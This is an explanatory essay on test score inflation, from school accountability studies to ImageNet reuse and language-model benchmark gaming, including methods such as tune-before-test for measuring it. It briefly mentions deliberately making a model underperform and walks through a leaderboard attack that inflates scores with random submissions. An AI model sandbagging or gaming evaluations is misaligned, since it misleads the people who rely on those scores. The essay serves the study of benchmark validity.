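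A smaller study by the same team shows how inflation can affect rankings of schools but not of students. About 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools took the TAAS and, a few weeks later, three other tests. The correlation between TAAS mathematics and another mathematics test was 0.46 across students but 0.02 across school averages. Averaging usually strengthens correlations because individual luck cancels out, and the three other tests correlated more closely with one another across schools (0.71 to 0.88) than across students (0.53 to 0.57).

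Differences in preparation between schools would produce this pattern. Students in the same school get much the same preparation, so averaging their scores doesn't remove its effect. School averages also vary much less than individual students' scores, so a modest difference in preparation can change how schools rank. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from 20 schools that they had not chosen to represent the state.

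Kentucky promised teachers money for better results on its state test, KIRIS. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron checked the gains against NAEP in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), which Klein and colleagues cite among the studies that found score inflation. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

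In the mid-1990s, Chicago began requiring third, sixth and eighth graders to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills or attend summer school, as the economist Brian Jacob explains in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. Scores on the Iowa test rose sharply, but Jacob found that younger students made no comparable gain on a state exam with lower stakes. An analysis of individual questions suggested that test-specific skills and greater effort contributed to the rise.

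Jacob's *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. The most recent study, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), compared 628 pairs of two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. State test scores rose faster than NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Two earlier studies, one of them Jacob's, had put the difference at 0.08. Even a difference of 0.05 can change the sign of a trend. In the periods since 2015, the average two-year change was +0.029 on state tests and −0.018 on NAEP.

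Even so, states that improved more on their own tests usually improved more on NAEP. After correcting for measurement error, Reardon and colleagues estimate the correlation at 0.74 to 0.83. They used this to predict changes on NAEP from state scores alone, subtracting the average excess in state gains and pulling extreme changes toward the mean. The predictions had a typical error of 0.033 standard deviations, compared with 0.047 for NAEP's own estimates, which are based on small samples. An inflated test can therefore give a better estimate of change than an uninflated one if its inflation is known and stable.

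The weak point of the calculation was that its accuracy varied between periods. When the team predicted periods left out of the calculation, the error was 0.030 for 2022–24 but 0.048 for 2015–17 and 0.057 for 2017–19, somewhat worse than using NAEP itself.

### Different content or inflated scores?

A gap between two tests doesn't prove that either is wrong. Suppose a state moves fractions into fourth grade and its teachers teach them well. Scores on the state test rise, but NAEP scores barely move if the fourth-grade NAEP test has few fractions questions, even though the students have learned something. Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability*, accepts this point but argues that diverging trends cast doubt on how far the gains generalize. Klein and colleagues asked how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country, but they left the question open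 because they did not compare the content of the two tests in detail.

In the 1991 study, Koretz and colleagues wrote a new test that covered the same content as Test B but used other formats, including open-ended questions. Open-ended questions are harder for everyone, so a lower score on them would not by itself show that Test B scores were inflated. To measure the extra difficulty, the team gave both tests in two other districts, one with low stakes and one with high stakes attached to a different test. They then used those results to adjust the scores for the difference in difficulty. After the adjustment, students in the district under study still scored 15 percentile points, or seven months, lower in mathematics on the new test than on Test B. In reading, they scored seven points, or three months, lower.

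Because the content matched and the adjustment had removed the difference in difficulty, the remaining gap probably came from preparation specific to Test B. This is stronger evidence than any comparison with NAEP, but collecting it requires a purpose-built test and districts willing to serve as comparisons.

Another approach looks for inflation inside the official test. Koretz and McCaffrey (2005), in *Using IRT DIF Methods to Evaluate the Validity of Score Gains*, explored adapting differential item functioning for this purpose. The technique usually compares students from different groups who have the same overall ability, and looks for questions that one group finds unusually easy. Comparing different years instead can show which questions have become easier by more than students' overall improvement would predict. If most of these questions use a format that recurs every year, coaching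 is a likely cause. The method can miss coaching that raises performance on all questions equally, because no question stands out.

Reardon and colleagues say that their 0.05 figure is consistent with both score inflation and the closer match between state tests and what the states teach. For most states, nobody has separated these two explanations.

### The saw-tooth

When a district or state replaces its test, scores typically fall and then climb again. Over several changes of test, this produces a sawtooth pattern, which Linn helped make well known. Hoff (2000) writes that scores usually start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, stay level for a few more, and then slowly decline. Koretz told him the pattern was "pretty much universal."

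The saw-tooth affects the level of scores and their trend at different times. Suppose students' real mastery grows by one point a year. Preparation for a new test adds six points to scores in the first year and half as much in each later year, because the easiest tricks come first.

| Year of the test | Mastery | Inflation | Score | Gain in score | Share of gain from inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
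| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | | |
| 1 | 51 | 6 | 57 | 7 | 86% |
| 2 | 52 | 9 | 61 | 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 53 | 10.5 | 63.5 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 4 | 54 | 11.25 | 65.25 | 1.75 | 43% |

The yearly gain is most misleading when the test is new, but the score itself becomes most misleading by the end of the test's life. Anyone following the scores would think progress had slowed from seven points a year to less than two, although students learned at the same pace throughout. If a new test replaced this one in year 5, the score would drop by about ten points even though mastery rose by one.

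Scores on a new test may also understate what students know at first. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, attributes the initial dip in scores to teachers' unfamiliarity with a new qualification and a shortage of past papers. Some of the early rise then corrects this underestimate, so scores become more accurate for a while, even though their rise overstates how much students have improved.

In *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, written for Ofqual, Newton gives the example of the GCSE, the exam that English and Welsh students have taken at about 16 since 1988. The share of results at grade C or above rose from 44% to 58% in English between 1988 and 1994, and from 37% to 47% in mathematics between 1988 and 1993, before leveling off. Under the previous exams, the shares had stayed fairly similar from year to year. Newton suggests that students' attainment may not have risen nearly as much. But the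 GCSE also brought new syllabuses and coursework, so teachers may also have become better at teaching the new material.

Not every test follows this cycle. In the 1991 study, mathematics scores recovered after the switch, but reading scores hardly did. A 2009 analysis by the Center on Education Policy, a Washington research group, found that state scores were as likely to keep rising or to fall as to level off (Sawchuk, 2009, *Study Says 'Plateau Effect' Not Pervasive*). Bruce Fuller, an education researcher at Berkeley, replied in Education Week (2009) that the gains had generally not appeared on NAEP, and that scores perhaps kept climbing mainly in states that rarely changed their tests. A steady rise therefore doesn't prove that scores are free of inflation.

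### From students to models

Like the teachers in these studies, AI developers know a test's format in advance and gain from higher scores. Each company also tends to prepare all its models in similar ways, as a school does its students, so a benchmark could rank models well within each company and still rank the companies badly. New versions of AI benchmarks may fail to detect preparation for a familiar kind of question, as the parallel form did in 1991.

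Low effort on an audit test may lower students' scores without affecting the trend. Klein and colleagues argue that motivation on NAEP should be fairly constant over time and so should not distort gains. Changes in effort are harder to dismiss on the official test, because students can try harder when the stakes rise. Effort is a smaller problem with AI models, which don't lose interest in a test that has no consequences, although a developer can deliberately make one underperform.

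The yearly change of students matters more. Each new class has never taken the test, and teachers have only the fixed hours of the school day to prepare it. Most of what carries over is the teachers' experience and their stock of old papers. An AI developer can reuse everything it collected for earlier models and add whatever has since appeared online, so gaming need not start again with each generation. A sudden jump in scores is also much weaker evidence of gaming for models than for third graders, because successive models can differ enormously in ability while successive classes are much alike.

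A major advantage of auditing models rather than students is that researchers can give an unfamiliar test to old and new models on the same day, as long as the old ones are still available. Koretz and colleagues could not give the third graders of 1986 a new test, so they had to rely on old scores and check whether changes in the student population could explain the decline.

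## Did years of reuse wear out the image recognition benchmarks?

In 2019, researchers gave fresh tests of this kind to a decade's worth of image recognition models. By then, the field had been scoring its models on the same two test sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. In ImageNet, a model must assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes, from snake species to laptops. CIFAR-10 is smaller, with tiny images in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Statistical theory suggested that reuse on this scale could make the scores meaningless.

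### Why reuse should cause false progress

The traditional rule is to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts it. If a model is built without any knowledge of the n test images, its test accuracy will be within roughly 1/√n of its true accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding estimates for many models. If researchers fix k models in advance and then test them all, the largest error is around √((log k)/n). If they can look at earlier scores before designing the next model, the error can reach around √(k/n). Ignoring constant factors, these errors are about 1 and 14 percentage points for 1,000 models and 50,000 images.

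*Adaptive overfitting* is false progress that results when people use earlier test scores to choose later models. It can happen even if nobody sees the test answers, because each score contains a little information about them.

Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrated this in *The Ladder* with an attack on a contest leaderboard. Suppose the public score depends on 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits 400 lists of coin flips. About half the lists will score slightly above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and takes a majority vote among them on each label. Voting adds up their small advantages, so the combined list gets about 57% of the labels right. It would still get 50% on any other labels, because the guesses were random.

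The Ladder guards against such attacks. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. With a margin of one percentage point, the published score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many submissions there are, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden labels. The error of the best published score grows at most with (log k/n)^(1/3), which increases much more slowly in k than √(k/n).

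In a simulated attack, the Ladder's scores stayed close to models' true performance, while scores quickly became inflated on the ordinary leaderboard used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest that had shown little overfitting, and the two systems produced nearly the same ranking. They suggested that reuse sometimes does little harm because people who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

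### Rebuilding the tests

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected Flickr photographs from about the same period as the originals, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the right object. The finished test had 10,000 images. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection that its creators had used.

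Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The models' rankings hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test | New test | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
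| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |

A drop in accuracy can come from adaptive overfitting, from harder images, or from chance. Chance could explain only about one point on a test of 10,000 images. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop changed over time. Researchers had tuned the later models after many more rounds of testing, so overfitting should have made those models lose the most. Instead, they lost the least. The straight lines that best fit the results were

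new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 (CIFAR-10)

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 (ImageNet)

with accuracies in percent. Each point gained on the old test thus came with 1.69 or 1.11 points on the new one.

Slopes above one partly reflect the ceiling at 100%, which leaves strong models less room to gain on the easier old test. On the log-odds scale, the gains on the new tests were only about nine-tenths as large as those on the old. This need not mean overfitting. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues describe, every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, and on a scale much like log-odds the slope is

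√(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of difficulty in the old and new tests. New images that vary slightly more in difficulty would therefore give a slope slightly below one.

The stronger evidence is that the slope did not fall among later models. On CIFAR-10, gains up to the level of ResNet-110 carried over at a rate of about 0.85 in log-odds, and gains beyond it at about 0.90. On ImageNet, the rate was about 0.9 both before and after VGG-19, a mid-range model. Overfitting that built up year after year should have lowered these rates.

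The study could not rule out overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount. Such overfitting would be a constant G in the score equation, which would distort the models' absolute scores but not the differences between them.

### Why the new ImageNet was harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that the lower scores came mostly from harder images. They measured how easy an image was by its *selection frequency*, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the object. They built another test from the images with the highest selection frequencies, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, while accuracy on the main new test was 11.8 points lower. Both new tests contained correctly labeled Flickr photographs of the same classes.

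The main test was supposed to match the original in selection frequency, the share of workers who selected each image. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that it did not, because the matching relied on noisy measurements from around ten workers per image. The original images had already passed a quality check, while the new candidates came from a pool with many poor images. If eight of ten workers selected a new image, it was therefore more likely to have scored above its true selection frequency by chance than an original image with the same result. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones by flipping each coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time and be matched with two-headed coins, but they would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

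Forty workers assessed each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurements had put the new images slightly ahead. Correcting for this bias in the first measurements reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). Most of the apparent inflation therefore came from a flaw in the audit test. The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting common to all models, or other differences between the images.

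### The Kaggle contests

Kaggle's contests avoid the problem of matching difficulty by randomly dividing each test set into a public part, which determines the scores contestants see during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. A submission that scores much better on the public part than on the private part probably overfits the public part.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the highest-scoring submissions, any effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets or had not been split at random. In one, the test data consisted of brain recordings from only seven people.

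This is better evidence than the rebuilt ImageNet on whether reuse inflates the level of scores, and it covers many kinds of data and models. However, Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit, and no contest lasts as long as ImageNet did. A rebuilt test for MNIST, the handwritten digits benchmark, also showed no overfitting, as Mania and colleagues note. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" that widespread reuse of standard benchmarks had not led to overfitting.

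### Why similar models wear a test out slowly

Mania and colleagues offer an explanation based on how similar the models were. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. This happened for 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently. All 66 models classified the same 27.8% of images correctly, and all 66 got the same 4.7% wrong.

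Testing many near-copies of a model gives fewer chances of an unusually lucky score than testing the same number of unrelated models, because near-copies tend to get the same images right and wrong. If two equally able models are both right or both wrong on 85% of images, their scores can differ only through the other 15%. With 50,000 images, the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points. For two independent models with 75.6% accuracy, which would agree on 63% of images, the standard deviation is about 0.27 points.

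By the standard calculation, researchers can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, provided they choose all the models beforehand. Accounting for how similar pairs of models are roughly quadruples that number. It rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that all models get the easy images right and make independent mistakes on the rest. The models do not quite meet this assumption, because they also share mistakes on hard images.

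Numbers this large matter because researchers adapt their models to earlier scores. The calculation therefore has to include every model they would have built if those scores had been different, and the number of possible models grows quickly. Mania and colleagues consider model similarity one part of the explanation and leave open whether it extends beyond image classification.

ImageNet's large number of classes probably also limited the damage from reuse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that reuse can do less damage when there are many possible answers. The coin-flip attack works well on yes-or-no labels, but a random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is almost always wrong. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), Arora and Zhang propose estimating overfitting from the length of the description needed to reproduce a model by an expert who knew the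 field only up to the benchmark's release. A short description can't contain much information about particular test images.

### New labels for the old images

All these checks assume that the labels are correct. ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked workers whether each picture showed it. Each image got only one label, even if it showed a desk with a computer, a monitor and a keyboard. Some labels were wrong, and some classes were practically identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses."

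Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, kept the images and replaced the labels. They had a varied set of models suggest labels. Where the models and the original label did not all agree, five people judged each suggestion. An image could now have several correct labels, and a model got credit for naming any of them. Among the less accurate half of the models they compared, each point gained on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

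The ceiling at 100% does not explain the slowdown. Measured in log-odds, the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-152 was about 1.16 times as large on the new labels as on the original ones, but the improvement from ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, the best single model in the study, was only 0.72 times as large. Noisy Student led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels and by 0.01 on the new ones.

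Beyer and colleagues found that part of the gap arose because models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's labeling procedure tended to favor. They calculated how well a model would do if it recognized everything in an image and then picked one of the correct labels at random. On images that ImageNet labels "desktop computer," such a model would match the original label about 30% of the time, because most of these images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. VGG-16, an older model, matched it 60% of the time, and Noisy Student 71%.

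This counts as gaming, although nobody intended it. The models also made real progress, since human reviewers found fewer clear mistakes in the more accurate ones. The new labels are limited to the original label and whatever some model suggested, but in a check against expert labels, the suggestions covered 97% of the correct ones.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) went further, using trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images from scratch. It found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images had more than one correct label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. The corrections raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a specialized model trained on ImageNet's labels, stayed at about 91%, so its lead shrank from 19 points to 14.

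The difference was clearest where the original label was wrong. On mislabeled images with a single correct label, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 only 36%, although EVA-02 had the highest overall accuracy of the ten models tested. One would expect this if EVA-02 had learned some of ImageNet's labeling errors. But the annotators could see suggestions from other models, which may have shifted the new labels toward those models' answers.

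### How both findings can hold

Recht and colleagues changed the images and kept the labeling procedure. Their test would have removed any advantage a model had gained by adapting to particular photographs, but not an advantage gained by learning patterns in how the labels were assigned. Beyer and colleagues kept the images and changed the labeling procedure, so their test could expose learned labeling patterns but could not show whether models had adapted to the particular photographs.

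The new ImageNet test thus resembles the parallel form in the 1991 school study, which had new questions of the same kinds and revealed no inflation. It also has the original test's faults. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 images are mislabeled, assuming that the two models they used behave the same way on both tests.

The studies also covered different models. The best model in the 2019 study scored 83% on the original ImageNet test, whereas Noisy Student scored 88%. Some of the slowdown that Beyer and colleagues found therefore occurred at accuracies that no model in the earlier study had reached. As models make fewer real mistakes, wrong or arbitrary labels account for a larger share of the answers still marked incorrect, so later gains are more likely to come from matching those labels.

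For most of the 2010s, ImageNet's model rankings and its trend of improvement held up well on new images, but the accuracy scores themselves depended heavily on which images the test contained. By 2020, the trend had become less reliable for the best models because of problems with the labels rather than reuse of the test set.

### What a shared training set prevented

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both came with a training set, and for years researchers mostly compared models trained on the same images. Nobody could gain an advantage by collecting more pictures that resembled the test, so a better score had to come from a better design or training method. All the models could learn the datasets' labeling habits from the same examples, so their opportunities for this kind of gaming were more equal, though some learned the habits better than others.

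Model rankings from ImageNet also held on other data. The Max Planck Institute essay describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The labels of the 50,000 ImageNet test images were public, so researchers could have trained on them, but by convention they used only the shared training set. As long as they did, information about the answers reached new models mainly through scores. A score on 50,000 images has 50,001 possible values, so it carries less than 16 bits of information. The full list of labels contains up to about 500,000 bits, so even a perfectly efficient attack would need more than 30,000 scores to recover it, whereas a copy of the labels in a model's training data supplies them all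 at once.

These restraints were already weakening by 2020. Several of the strongest models that Beyer and colleagues tested, including BiT-L, had been trained on additional data. Developers of language models choose nearly all the training data, so one developer may train on the test task far more than another.

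## How much of language models' gains came from preparing for the test?

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 language models to find out how much of the newer models' advantage came from training on the kind of task the benchmarks test. They split the models into those released before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such training around then. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction data (requests paired with good answers) into *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. Google's Gemma team and Meta's Llama 3 team tried different mixes of data and checked how each affected benchmark scores.

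Developers can also automate the selection. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes training a simple classifier to recognize the documents most similar to benchmark examples, then keeping only the top-scoring 10% of the text. None of these methods needs test questions from the benchmark, so they count as training on the test task, not contamination.

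### Older and newer models at equal compute

The study focused on two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022–2024. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects, and GSM8K consists of grade school math problems that take several steps to solve. The study's 56 models were all base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later training that turns them into chatbots. They had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

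Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers compared models at equal *training compute*. They estimated this at six operations per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The newer Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.2 × 10²³, so the two are a fair match despite their different sizes. The researchers then fitted the equation

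accuracy = r + α × max(0, log K − k) + θN

where K is training compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and k marks the amount of compute below which models only guess. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Next, they trained all the models on the same practice material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark. Older models improved a lot, some from random guessing, while newer models improved little, as one would expect if they had already had this kind of practice.

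The researchers also showed that practice alone can create such a lead. They gave copies of the older models some of the practice material, and the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The correction, which gave both copies and originals further practice, reduced the difference to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

The main result held with the dividing line moved to September 2023 or January 2024, and with the most favorable training settings chosen for the newer models only. It also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, where the gap between older and newer models fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and this lead also disappeared after equal practice, so the date itself may not be what matters.

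Some genuine progress could still be too small for the comparison to detect. In a related analysis by the same team, the standard error of the remaining difference was 0.9 points on MMLU and 3.2 on GSM8K, so a true lead of up to about 6 points on GSM8K would fit the data. The comparison also excludes gains from using more compute, which kept raising scores even after equal practice.

To measure progress since November 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy reached at each level of compute, with and without the models released after that date. When every model got the same practice, the area between the two curves shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Most of the apparent gain in efficiency on these benchmarks therefore came from practice, whether or not the practice also taught the models something useful.

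Practice also changed how scores grew with scale. As released, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until training compute reached about 10²² operations, and then improved quickly, a pattern researchers call *emergence*. After 64,000 practice questions, the improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much. Some smaller models evidently had relevant knowledge that they could not show in multiple-choice form without practice.

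### The same questions in another format

If newer models had only memorized MMLU, their advantage should be limited to MMLU. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this with two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Researchers normally score both by the *cloze* method. The prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists all the options, and the model answers with a letter.

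The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

In the cloze format, where models don't choose a lettered answer, the newer models had no significant lead on any of the three benchmarks. When the same ARC and HellaSwag questions required choosing a letter, the newer models led by more than 11 points. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, because they should have helped in the cloze format too.

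The cloze version of MMLU works as an audit test because it covers the same content in a format that developers had less reason to prepare for. By this measure, the newer models had about as much knowledge as older ones with the same training compute, but they were better at multiple-choice questions.

New benchmarks did not solve the problem. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, replaced the benchmarks on its leaderboard, partly because of contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on five of the new benchmarks and again found that newer models outscored older ones on all five.

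| Benchmark | Gap as released | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

These gaps are smaller partly because the benchmarks are harder and all the models scored closer together. After equal practice, the gap remained statistically significant only on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5, possibly because the practice material suited these two poorly. For example, MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, practice reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. The remaining gap could still be genuine improvement.

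### How tune-before-test works

The correction in this study is a form of *tune-before-test*, which gives every model the same task-specific training before scoring it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied it to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take the benchmark's own training questions, which are separate from its test questions, and set some aside for validation.
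2. Train a copy of every model on the remaining training questions for five passes, once at each of three learning rates (how much the model changes at each step).
3. Keep the version of each model that does best on the validation questions.
4. Score that version on the test questions and rank the models.

This produced 1,464 tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark. The researchers measured how well the rankings from different benchmarks agreed using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without tuning, τ averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks ordered about 76% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties. With tuning, τ averaged 0.76, which means they agreed on about 88% of pairs and disagreed half as often. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

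Before tuning, even benchmarks of the same skill often disagreed. With tuning, agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a question-answering benchmark, had been an outlier, but its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Better agreement between tests of the same ability is evidence of convergent validity. Discriminant validity did not improve in the same way, because after tuning, scores on benchmarks of different subjects agreed almost as closely as scores on benchmarks of the same subject. A single statistical factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and for 93% among the Qwen models alone. Tuned scores therefore seem to be a good guide to which model is stronger overall, but they reveal little about whether a model is particularly good at mathematics or medicine.

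The method requires training data, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. It also requires training the models being tested, which some companies don't easily allow outsiders to do. The evidence therefore comes from models with openly available weights, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

### Practicing on the test without the answers

The choice of practice material can also affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained the same small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

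Their alternative, published in March 2026, needs only one problem with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to make such answers more likely. The model first practices on the solved problem, which teaches it what the task looks like and how to present an answer. It then practices on the test questions without the official answers. For each question it writes 32 solutions, and those that reach the most common answer earn the reward.

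Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to models that other developers had built by training it further. According to the published scores, the further training had improved accuracy by an average of 27 points. After all the models received the same practice, the average gap nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the further-trained models. Results for smaller Qwen models and some Llama models were similar.

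The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were an exception and kept their lead, which shows that the procedure does not make all models look alike. Their developers had used *distillation*, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. The models may have learned something from the stronger model's solutions that brief practice could not teach.

Differences in test conditions may account for part of the 27-point change, because most of the scores before practice came from the models' original papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the scores after practice themselves.

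Practicing on the test questions could be contamination, because a model might exploit the questions themselves and not only the official answers. To check for this, Wang and Heckel had several models practice on one half of MATH500 and scored them on both halves. The two scores were nearly the same, so the models had not merely adapted to the questions they practiced on.

The one solved problem can be essential. A model that practiced on a medical diagnosis benchmark without it learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because consistent answers were enough to earn the reward. With the full procedure, the small model Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3% on this benchmark, and MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Their original scores had apparently understated their ability, which is the negative gaming that an unfamiliar format causes.

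### Does equal tuning hide real differences?

Models still differed widely after tuning, which counts against the objection that enough training on any task will bring all models to about the same level. In the study of 56 models, training compute explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after tuning, up from 94% before. If tuning had erased real differences, the advantage of models with more compute should have faded.

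The rankings might still reflect how well models respond to tuning rather than how good they were beforehand. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the untuned models predicted text written in 2025, after all the models in the study had been released. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after tuning (τ = 0.78). The tuning had therefore brought out differences that already existed. Agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51), although instruction tuning itself tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

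It is harder to rule out that tuning teaches the ability itself. Suppose newer models really had become better at mathematics because their developers included more of it in pretraining. Tuning older models on 600,000 math problems could teach them the same mathematics, and the gap would close even though it had reflected a real difference in ability.

MMLU's practice material is unlikely to have taught the older models the history or law they were missing, because most of it tests reading comprehension, as Wang and Heckel note. The cloze format also closed the gap without any training. If the target ability is knowledge, nearly all of the 7-point lead on MMLU therefore looks like gaming in the sense used here.

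The 19-point lead on GSM8K is more ambiguous, because practicing school math problems also teaches school math. The newer models were also somewhat better at the much harder problems of MATH Level 5, and they kept most of that small lead after practice. This hints at some genuine improvement, although the team suspects that the practice material lacked the mathematical notation those problems use. The study does show that older models could close the GSM8K gap with a modest amount of extra training.

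Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that plans to train a model on its own records needs to know how good the model will be afterwards, so tuned scores are the better guide. Someone who uses a chatbot as sold benefits from any practice its developer has already given it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using tuned scores alongside ordinary ones.

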